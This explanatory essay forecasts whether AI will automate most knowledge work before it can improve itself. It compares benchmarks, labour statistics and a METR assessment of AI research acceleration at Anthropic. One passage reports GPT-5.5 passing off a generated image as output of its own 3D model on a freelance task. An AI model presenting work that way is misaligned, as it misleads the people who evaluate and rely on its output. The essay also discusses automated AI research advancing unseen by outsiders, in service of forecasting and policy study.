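# Will AI automate white-collar work before it can improve itself, and how long would the gap be?

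## The two thresholds and the question of which comes first

White-collar work, also called knowledge work, is work that people do mainly by reading, writing, talking and calculating, usually at a computer. Lawyers, accountants, programmers and administrators do it, as do the thousands of researchers who design, build and test new AI systems at the leading AI companies. AI already does a growing share of the work in all these jobs. Forecasters disagree about whether it will first take over most office jobs or the small field of improving AI.

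AI research differs from other office work, such as bookkeeping, because automating it produces better AI, which can then do the research better still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. If RSI begins early, AI might master the rest of office work within months. If it begins late, the world could spend years with AI that can run an office but still needs people to improve it.

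Forecasting which event will come first, and how long the gap will be, requires a test for each event. Many tests are in use, and the choice among them can reverse the predicted order.

### Soft AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do what people can do, is a poor forecasting target. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI.

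In March 2026, the engineer and essayist Daniel Miessler distinguished two types of AGI in *We Are Confusing Two Types of AGI* (Miessler, 2026). He defines soft AGI as a product that imitates general learning well enough to replace knowledge workers, and hard AGI as a technology that actually learns as generally as a human and so can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as any human. Employers have little reason to care about the difference. A language model with memory files, checklists and connections to the company's software might count as soft AGI even if a computer scientist would call it a trick. A product passes Miessler's test if it can go through onboarding, take instructions from a manager, deal with the team and deliver finished work. He puts companies' worldwide spending on knowledge workers at $50 trillion but gives no source. That would be nearly half of world output, so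 the figure is best read only as a sign that the market is very large.

The term seems to be Miessler's alone; other forecasters have the idea but use other words for it. Miessler earlier wrote of "functional" and "technical" AGI. *Functional vs. Technical AGI* defined the functional kind as AI that could replace a knowledge worker from 2022. The date is useful because the standard would otherwise rise every year as workers get better tools. He thought functional AGI would probably come before technical AGI, and that if the technical kind came first, it would bring the functional kind with it. That claim is about soft and hard AGI, and it doesn't settle whether soft AGI comes before RSI, since an AI might become very good at AI research while still learning quite differently from humans.

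Miessler also doesn't say how many workers the product must be able to replace. For a forecast, the sensible reading is "most", so soft AGI is AI good enough to replace most knowledge workers, whether or not it learns as generally as they do.

### What AI research consists of

To understand the RSI threshold, it helps to know how companies make better models. A modern AI model is a huge collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model does well on its training material. This takes an enormous amount of computing power, or "compute". A training run for a leading model can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Because a failed run of that size is so expensive, researchers first test their ideas in experiments, many of which are much smaller runs. These experiments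 also use compute. So does running a finished model, which is called inference, whether the model is answering customers or doing research itself.

AI models improve with more compute and with better methods, which get more out of the same compute. Finding those methods is most of an AI researcher's job. The gains from better methods have been large. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 each year.

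Much of this research is ordinary software engineering. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, describes it in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* as finding optimizations in complex software, designing and testing experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use the models. The rest is what researchers call "research taste", the judgement about which direction to pursue, which experiments to spend scarce compute on, and what a puzzling result means. An AI could be excellent at the engineering but have poor research taste, in which case a company would still need its senior researchers.

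### Recursive self-improvement, loose and strict

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design machines better than itself. He argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, explained the programming term "recursive" with the example of finding someone's ancestors by asking who their parents are, then asking the same question about those parents, and so on. In recursive self-improvement,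 the repeated request is to build a better AI.

Since then, writers have coined many more terms. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) collected the terms from more than two dozen publications and found that nobody has reused most of them. RSI is still in use, but with several meanings. A research note by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorts these by strength. Some people say RSI is happening whenever AI contributes at all to better AI. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and a third group requires AI to do the whole job without people. The note drops RSI as a technical term.

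Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, belongs in the third group. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines RSI as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and says the company is not there yet. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) a simpler test, in which someone tells the system "Make a better version of yourself" and it does so on its own. Lermen's definition, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, is stricter. It requires a system that understands its own workings and edits them directly, so AI systems that build a separate successor would not qualify. That restriction seems unhelpful for forecasting the gap, because AI researchers could greatly speed up progress without editing themselves.

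The definition of RSI affects how one interprets METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, distinguished two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball took METR's result as good evidence of weak recursion but saw almost no evidence of strong recursion, since people were presumably still specifying the tasks. Someone who counts any feedback as RSI could conclude from the same study that the threshold had already been crossed.

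Cunningham and colleagues replace the disputed word with three narrower terms, and it pays to keep them apart.

AI research is *automatable* when AI can, by itself, make technological improvements at least as good as those human researchers make, at the same cost. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human labour, compute or any other outside input. An *intelligence explosion*, in their usage, is a mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. (Chan and colleagues use the same phrase for something milder, years of advances squeezed into months or less, so anyone quoting a probability of an "intelligence explosion" should check which one the forecaster meant.)

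Good went straight from the first of these to the last. That step can fail, because ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or because something other than research labour, such as compute, may limit progress. Suppose each generation of AI doubles what the research workforce can do in a month, but the next round of improvements takes three times as much work as the last. Each generation then takes 50% longer than the one before, and progress slows down even though no human is doing any research. If the next round takes only one and a half times as much work, each generation takes 25% less time than the one before, and progress speeds up. For progress to speed up, a 1% gain in the efficiency of the methods has to raise the rate of further gains by more than 1%. Someone can therefore believe in automated research and doubt the rest. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*,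 expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually but doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

The dependence is also loose in the other direction. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the human workforce to stop growing, but not to disappear, so a laboratory could in principle reach it while keeping all its researchers, before AI could replace them.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

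The most detailed published forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its members largely avoid the word AGI and instead forecast dates for a series of milestones, three of which matter here.

The Automated Coder comes first. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This covers the engineering part of AI research but not research taste.

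The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) covers both coding and research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The detailed definition in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also rules out brute force by limiting the AI to 1% of the company's compute for research taste and 5% for coding. Older definitions were much stricter, requiring an AI that did the best researcher's job thirty times faster and in thirty times as many copies. That version still appears in surveys, and the difference makes old and new SAR dates hard to compare.

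Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the *AI Futures Model*'s test, the system must be able to fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them simultaneously on half of the country's AI computing power.

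SAR therefore represents the RSI threshold and TED-AI the white-collar one, though neither fits exactly. The SAR test compares AI working without people to people working without AI. A company could prefer the AI in that comparison and still get its best results from using both. Cunningham quotes a scale from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra that makes this distinction. At "parity", removing the AIs from a field would slow it down more than removing the people. Only at "supremacy" would removing the people speed the field up. SAR is a demanding form of parity, so human researchers might still be worth their pay for some time after AI reaches it. SAR also guarantees only that AI can do the research, not that the research would lead to self-sustaining acceleration.

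TED-AI has a more serious problem as a stand-in for soft AGI, because it sets the bar far too high. Most knowledge workers are not top experts, and an AI could replace them without being one. AI research is also a cognitive task that people can do remotely, so an AI that beats the top experts at virtually all such tasks will almost certainly beat them at AI research, unless it is one of the few exceptions. Using TED-AI as the white-collar threshold therefore more or less guarantees a forecast in which RSI comes first or the two arrive together. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, but the order of those two milestones is weak evidence about when AI will be able to replace an ordinary claims handler or paralegal.

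### Three orders and a sign

The gap is the date of the RSI threshold minus the date of the soft AGI threshold. If AI becomes able to replace most knowledge workers in mid-2027 and reaches the RSI threshold at the start of 2029, the gap is one and a half years. A negative gap means RSI came first.

White-collar work will be automated first if AI can do ordinary office tasks while still lacking research taste, or if AI research runs short of something that offices don't need, such as compute for experiments. RSI will come first if AI companies automate their own work before anyone else's. Chan and colleagues think this may well happen, partly because that work is digital and has many clear measures of success.

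The thresholds could also fall so close together that their order hardly matters, and RSI itself could cause this. Zvi reasons in *Quickly, There's No Time* that anyone who has a SAR can use it to build better AI and so get to TED-AI quickly. If that is right, negative gaps should be short. But a negative gap could last a good while in a scenario that Cunningham and colleagues describe, where AI improves rapidly at the narrow skills useful for AI research and much more slowly at the broad skills needed in the rest of the economy.

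Two confusions about terms can change estimates of the gap by years. The first is between work that AI could do and work that people have stopped doing. In July 2026, Miessler announced that his threshold had probably been crossed. In *I Think AGI Just Happened* (2026), he was 85% sure that Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that lets staff assign tasks to an AI colleague in the office chat program Slack, could replace an average knowledge worker. He based this on the product's documentation and a company webinar, and the employee Claude replaces in his essay is imaginary. At most, this shows that some office work had become automatable, meaning that AI could do it as well and as cheaply as people. Work is automated only when AI actually does it, and the adoption lag is the time between work becoming automatable and being automated.

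AI companies can use a better model in their own research almost immediately, while other employers have to deal with contracts, regulators, old software and habits. So a forecaster who dates RSI by what AI can do, and soft AGI by jobs lost, includes an adoption delay only in the soft AGI date. In the example above, suppose that replacing most office workers takes five years from the day AI can do their jobs. Measured by jobs lost, the white-collar threshold moves to the middle of 2032, and the gap changes from plus one and a half years to minus three and a half.

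The other confusion is on the research side, between AI being able to do the research and progress sustaining its own acceleration. If the first happens at the start of 2029 and the second only in 2031, the gap in the same example is either one and a half or three and a half years, depending on which event the forecaster meant.

The table pairs some of the tests in use.

| Test for soft AGI | Test for RSI | Which comes first | Gap |
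|---|---|---|---|
| A product could replace an average knowledge worker (Miessler) | AI develops its own successor unaided (Anthropic) | White-collar work, already in July 2026 if Miessler is right | Positive |
| The same | AI is a key input to better AI (weak recursion) | RSI, years ago | Negative |
| TED-AI | SAR | RSI, almost by definition | Negative or near zero |
| AI has actually replaced most knowledge workers | SAR | RSI, unless adoption is very fast or SAR very late | Probably negative |
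| AI could replace most knowledge workers | SAR | Open | Open |
| AI could replace most knowledge workers | Self-sustaining acceleration | Open | Open |

The last two rows are the ones worth forecasting, because each defines both thresholds by what AI can do and neither settles in advance which comes first. Anyone who cares about jobs can then forecast adoption separately.

### Why the order matters

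If AI automates white-collar work before AI research, the public would get a warning that is hard to miss, because employers would be able to buy AI that can replace most office workers. There would be much less warning if research were automated first. AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues point out that substantial automation could happen inside these companies without outsiders seeing it. If an intelligence explosion began that way, governments would have little time to prepare for its effects, including disruption of the labour market.

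For workers, a long positive gap would mean that AI spread through offices while its abilities were still improving at a roughly familiar pace. If RSI came first, the technology could change several times while firms were still installing the first version. Even a long gap would not guarantee a gentle change. METR treats the effect of AGI on wages and employment as contested, and as dependent on how fast capabilities advance, how quickly firms adopt them and what regulation stands in the way.

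If AI automates white-collar work first, the revenue might shorten the wait for RSI. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, higher economic output pays for more compute and data, which can ease the bottlenecks on AI research. Companies selling AI that could do most office work would earn a great deal, and they could spend the proceeds on the chips their researchers lack. A company trying to reach RSI first would have to buy those chips with investors' money and revenue from its less capable products.

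## Measuring how far white-collar work has been automated

Evidence about soft AGI ranges from tests of what AI can do to employment statistics. A company can test a new model within days of finishing it, but the model's effect on employment might take years to appear. The tests tend to overstate how useful AI would be in an office, and the statistics tend to miss what it can already do.

### Tests built from paid work

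Researchers compare AI models on standard sets of tasks called benchmarks. Most resemble exams, but OpenAI designed GDPval to resemble a job. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that individually account for more than 5% of US output. Workers in these 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and include preparing a price quote for a medical equipment customer and drawing a stage plan for a touring band.

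For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The AI's score is the share of comparisons in which the experts judge its work as good or better. When OpenAI launched the test in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score, 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score had risen to 74% by February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

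Ties count in the AI's favour, so an AI needs a score above 50% to match the professionals. GPT-5.2 won half of its comparisons and tied another 21%, for a score of about 71%. Two equally good professionals who tied that often would each win 39.5% of the time and score about 60%. By this standard, AI had overtaken the experts by early 2026.

The newest models are harder to compare with people. OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, an omission that TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called odd. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, in which models compete against each other. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, on a scale that puts one of DeepSeek's models at 1600. By the usual formula for such ratings,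 Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model, but these ratings don't provide a win rate against people. An earlier version of the scale put human experts near 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, but that number can't be compared with the new ratings because the two scales are different.

GDPval's bigger weakness is that the AI gets one complete set of instructions and all the files it needs, and hands in one piece of work. In an office, finding out what the task is can be a large part of doing it. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that depend on private data, a company's own software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. When they gave the models less context, performance fell.

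Scores are far lower on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI. The index consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for clients on the online marketplace Upwork. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives medians of 11.5 hours and $200 per project, though a few large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

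At launch, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported pass rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. A figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 also circulated, but it covered only the 218 projects that evaluators had finished before the US government restricted the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best score today is probably higher.

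GPT-5.5 scores 85% on GDPval and 6% on RLI. Much of the difference comes from the type of work. RLI's projects had to be ones that people could judge by looking or listening, so many of them are 3D models, animation, audio and architectural drawings, at which AI is weaker than at text. An AI could fail at most of these and still be able to process insurance claims. GDPval's documents and spreadsheets are closer to what most office workers produce, but RLI has the advantage of using projects that somebody actually paid for.

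Brand and Burnham compare both with APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor that covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each task comes with irrelevant files, as it would on a real shared drive. The best model scored only 30% in February 2026, but Mercor's task writers deliberately made the tasks hard for AI, so the irrelevant files don't fully explain the low score.

| Test | Kind of work | Average time for a person | Who judges | Best score |
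|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts, against a professional's work | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI, against a list of facts | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| RLI | Design, video, audio, architecture, some data and web work | 29 hours | Evaluators, against a freelancer's work | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

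Part of the rise in RLI scores came from giving agents more resources. In the first evaluations, agents had an hour and a budget of $30 for each project. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, $150 and a second AI that criticised its drafts. An employer could provide the same, so the 15.8% is a fair measure of what the system can do, but the rise in scores overstates how much the models themselves improved.

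The budget also matters because work is automatable only if AI does it as cheaply as people. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, well above the freelancers' average price. The actual cost was lower, because the Center set the limit high enough that most attempts wouldn't reach it. A client could reduce the cost further by giving AI only the projects it usually gets right, but would also have to pay someone to check the work.

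Checking the work is also hard to automate. The Center built an AI judge that gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator rather than from its crude 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. The AI judge still ranked the systems in roughly the right order, so AI-graded scores are useful for ranking models but not for estimating how much work they can do.

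On RLI, the odds against the best agent succeeding on a project fell from 39 to 1 to about 5.3 to 1 in eight months, a sevenfold improvement. If the odds kept improving at that rate, they would be even early in 2027. That date is better treated as an early limit than as a forecast, because the trend is drawn through only two points and the second benefited from better conditions. AI's success rate on RLI also doesn't fall as projects get longer, so AI may not master short projects before long ones. For example, AI still fails at transcribing music, which is quick for a musician, but current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

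In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that AI mostly improves a little at many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. If this continues, the share of work that AI can do will rise steadily, and the date of soft AGI will depend on the share a forecaster chooses as the threshold.

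### From tasks to whole jobs

None of these tests measures whether AI can hold a job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, a researcher gave AI agents three tasks from his own work. One agent rebuilt an interactive economic model as a working website, but the model gave wrong results. Another wrote an article with so many small errors that, even after about forty comments, he would rather have started again. A third tried to copy a finished article onto a publishing site and invented the footnotes. He gave AI even odds of being able to do the website task by late 2027, the copying task by mid-2028 and the writing task by around the end of 2028.

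Agents have improved a lot since then, and those dates may now be too late. His other point holds up better. He didn't expect to lose his job when AI could do all three tasks, because he would move to whatever AI still did badly. If AI learned to write good questions for the organisation's podcast, for instance, he would add value by asking follow-up questions during the recording. A forecast that dates a job's automation by when AI can do the last of its current tasks will probably be too early, because the tasks change as AI takes over some of them.

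Some newer tests are meant to cover longer stretches of work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* has 91 tasks, drawn from projects that each span several weeks and involve thousands of files. Yet the AI starts each task without the work it handed in the week before, and the published ratings compare models only with each other. A test of soft AGI would have to measure whether AI can use earlier experience, as a human employee does when remembering last week's meeting.

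### Usage and revenue

Usage data show what people do with AI outside the artificial conditions of a test, but the number of users is a poor guide to how much work they use it for. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts essay on how fast AI will spread, quotes a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Use has grown since, but it still matters whether a figure counts people or hours. Even hours of use don't show whether AI is helping an employee with a report or means the employer no longer needs that employee.

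Revenue at least shows what customers think AI is worth. OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is 1.7% of the $3 trillion that US workers earn in GDPval's 44 occupations.

The percentage overstates how much labour AI has replaced, since OpenAI's revenue comes from all over the world, includes spending by people using ChatGPT at home, and often comes from helping workers rather than replacing them. But it also leaves out OpenAI's large competitors and doesn't account for how cheap AI is. If AI costs a tenth as much as a person, $50 billion of AI could do work that would have cost $500 billion, or a sixth of the $3 trillion.

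If AI took over half the work in those occupations at a tenth of the price, it would bring in only $150 billion a year. A forecaster waiting for AI revenue to approach the total pay of office workers could therefore miss that point entirely, and competition could even make revenue fall while AI did more of the work. Accounting methods also make revenue harder to interpret. For example, the $70 billion in annual revenue that many outlets reported for OpenAI in September counted sales through partners in full.

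### What firms report

Employer surveys are a more direct measure. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 5,000 executives, and about nine in ten said AI had so far not affected their firm's productivity or employment. Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who worked on the survey, called this a puzzle in a press release from Upwork (2026), because firms have adopted AI almost everywhere but the productivity gains are hard to see.

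A firm's output per worker varies from year to year for many reasons, so executives would not notice a 1% gain from AI. Employees who finish early with AI's help also have little reason to tell their managers. The answers also reflect experience with older models than those now on sale. But an executive would certainly notice if AI had replaced half the office. The survey is therefore very strong evidence that AI had not replaced most knowledge workers when the executives answered, but only weak evidence that it has had no effect.

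### Jobs, layoffs and hiring

The employment figures are consistent with this. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and employers cut payrolls by 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is a tiny change in a workforce of well over 100 million, though it suggests that hiring has stalled. Total employment can also stay steady while particular fields lose jobs. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports the bank Goldman Sachs's estimate that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than past trends would predict. AI could be removing office jobs and creating construction jobs at the same time.

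Goldman also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count might be too high, because a company in trouble may prefer to attribute its layoffs to AI. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that every company he and his co-author looked at in a study of software layoffs was under financial pressure. The count might also be too low, because a firm that stops hiring junior staff has no layoffs to announce.

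Several economists have therefore looked at young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth in relative terms, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, and only suggestive evidence of slower hiring among the young. The two results are compatible, since young people who can't find a first job in an exposed occupation may stay at university or take other work instead of becoming unemployed. Neither result shows how much of the slowdown AI caused, because hiring can slow for many other reasons.

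The clearest signs of replacement come from freelancing, where a client who no longer needs a person doesn't post the job. The Chinese business site Huxiu collected the figures in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Upwork's managers acknowledged early in 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. An outside firm that counted 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025 found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

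AI is the most natural explanation for why small and simple jobs fell most, although the general decline suggests that some clients left Upwork for other reasons, which may include rival platforms. More demanding work has grown. Upwork reports that the volume of professional services in which experts use AI rose by 72% in a year, and earnings from that work rose by 22%. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours.

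Translation shows why these results don't carry over to ordinary employment. Narayanan points out that the number of employed translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI came close to human quality almost a decade ago. As translation got cheaper, people wanted more of it. The number of radiologists has also grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that the job would nearly disappear. Employment can therefore stay the same even when AI does most of the original tasks, so forecasters judging whether white-collar work has been automated should look at whether people or AI do the work, as well as at how many people have jobs.

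### Why adoption lags behind ability

Small freelance contracts are also where AI is likely to spread fastest, because the client has no employee to dismiss, the job comes with written instructions, and a mistake does little harm. Most office work has none of these advantages, which explains much of the adoption lag.

Reliability is the obstacle companies mention most often, according to Narayanan. An agent with a 70% success rate might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so an employer can give it those and keep people for the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, so someone has to check everything. Benchmarks usually report both agents as 70% accurate. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately, based on whether agents give consistent results, cope with small changes, recognise their own mistakes and avoid disastrous ones. Across models from a period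 of about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Employers remain responsible for their AI's mistakes, so they may prefer a slower human to an agent that could delete a customer database. Second Thoughts cites as a warning a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After a few such failures, cautious employers will want a long record of success before they let AI work alone.

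In some professions, the law requires a licensed person, such as a doctor, lawyer or auditor, to approve certain decisions, however good the AI's work is. Legislators can change those rules, but they have good reasons to keep some of them, and the professions have an interest in keeping the rest.

Much of what employees know has also never been written down. A new worker learns from colleagues which customer needs a phone call before an invoice, or which figures the finance director distrusts. AI can't learn this from the internet, and companies may not want to share it even if they could.

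The slowest change is usually to the organisation itself. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced their central steam engines with electric motors and changed nothing else, which brought little benefit. The large gains came when they powered each machine separately and rebuilt the factory around an assembly line, which took about 40 years. Narayanan expects AI to follow the same course. He thinks the reorganisation will take a couple of decades and has barely begun.

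Even when AI does one part of a job very well, the rest of the job can limit the gains. In Narayanan's breakdown of software engineering, writing and debugging code is perhaps a third of an engineer's work, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and for free, the other two-thirds would remain. Each engineer could then produce at most one and a half times as much, so a company could not maintain its output with a tenth of its engineers.

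### Would a drop-in worker be different?

Narayanan concludes that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is part of a wider view that he and Sayash Kapoor call "AI as normal technology", which holds that AI may be as important as electricity but will change the economy over decades because people and institutions have to adapt. He thinks laboratories could achieve recursive self-improvement, but not that it would remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. If he is right, the gap measured by jobs lost could be negative, with AI improving itself many years before it displaces white-collar workers.

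The main reply is that earlier technologies, such as the electric motor, spread slowly because people had to rearrange their work around them, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could adapt itself to the work. It could read the company's manuals, ask staff for missing information and train other AIs. A soft AGI, by Miessler's definition, could go through onboarding like any new employee, so the company wouldn't have to change its organisation chart. Second Thoughts adds that competition may overcome caution, because a few start-ups, or firms in lightly regulated countries, could adopt AI early and undercut everyone else, much as Uber expanded by disregarding taxi laws.

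Narayanan answers that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the electric motor replaced a steam engine, and people still had to do all the thinking. The soft AGI threshold depends on whether AI can do that thinking. Part of what Narayanan calls the adoption lag is therefore a lack of ability. If AI can't pick up unwritten knowledge or notice its own errors, his estimate of decades is plausible, but AI also hasn't reached soft AGI.

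He denies that AI companies can remove these obstacles, but there is still little evidence on this. A five- or ten-point gain in reliability is small but real, and the companies have good reason to work on the problem now that customers complain about it. Better models could also learn a firm's habits from its emails and meetings if the firm gave them access. But better models would not change licensing laws or settle who is liable for a bad decision. A drop-in worker would therefore shorten the lag a great deal in ordinary administration, where few such rules apply, and much less in medicine or law.

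### Where the threshold stands in December 2026

AI probably could not yet replace most knowledge workers, although it is close. GDPval leaves little doubt that it already matches or beats professionals on most desk tasks that can be fully described in writing. No published test shows AI holding an ordinary office job for months, which involves remembering, asking and checking, and results from RLI and the reliability studies suggest that it would often fail. But companies have improved their models since those tests, so AI could become capable of replacing most knowledge workers some time before anyone has good evidence of it. A date between early 2027 and 2029 fits what is known, and the earlier half seems more likely because scores have risen so quickly.

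AI has not replaced most knowledge workers. It has taken over some small freelance jobs and may be making it harder for young people to start their careers, but most firms report no effect. If Narayanan is right about reorganisation, AI would not replace most knowledge workers until the 2040s at the earliest. If AI becomes a drop-in worker, it could take over much of ordinary office work within a few years of the "could" date, and the licensed professions some time later.

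## Measuring how far AI research has been automated

Thousands of employers can report what AI does in their offices, but the research that matters for the RSI threshold happens inside a handful of companies. These companies use models that nobody outside has seen, and they have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. Outsiders had to judge the automation of AI research by public benchmark scores and what the companies chose to disclose until late 2026, when Anthropic let outside evaluators look at its internal data.

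### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of the evaluator METR worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered models that Anthropic had not released.

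METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the team accepted the doubling, but they still disagreed about the evidence, and there were good reasons for doubt. Research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, and progress also depends on compute, so the overall pace could double only if some other input had grown enormously.

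The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of AI capability. A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index links overlapping benchmarks so that forecasters can compare models released years apart. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

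METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, while other causes probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders can't tell whether it comes from a calculation or from the team's general impression.

People were still running the research. Employees told METR that AI was speeding them up mainly as an assistant, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers did describe "signs of life", early hints that such contributions might come soon. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would prevent further progress within twelve months, but it has little confidence in that finding because it changed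 its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the project.

### How firm the doubling is

The confidence interval overstates the estimate's precision because it assumes one way of analysing the scores. According to Bot Mutiny, other choices give METR estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

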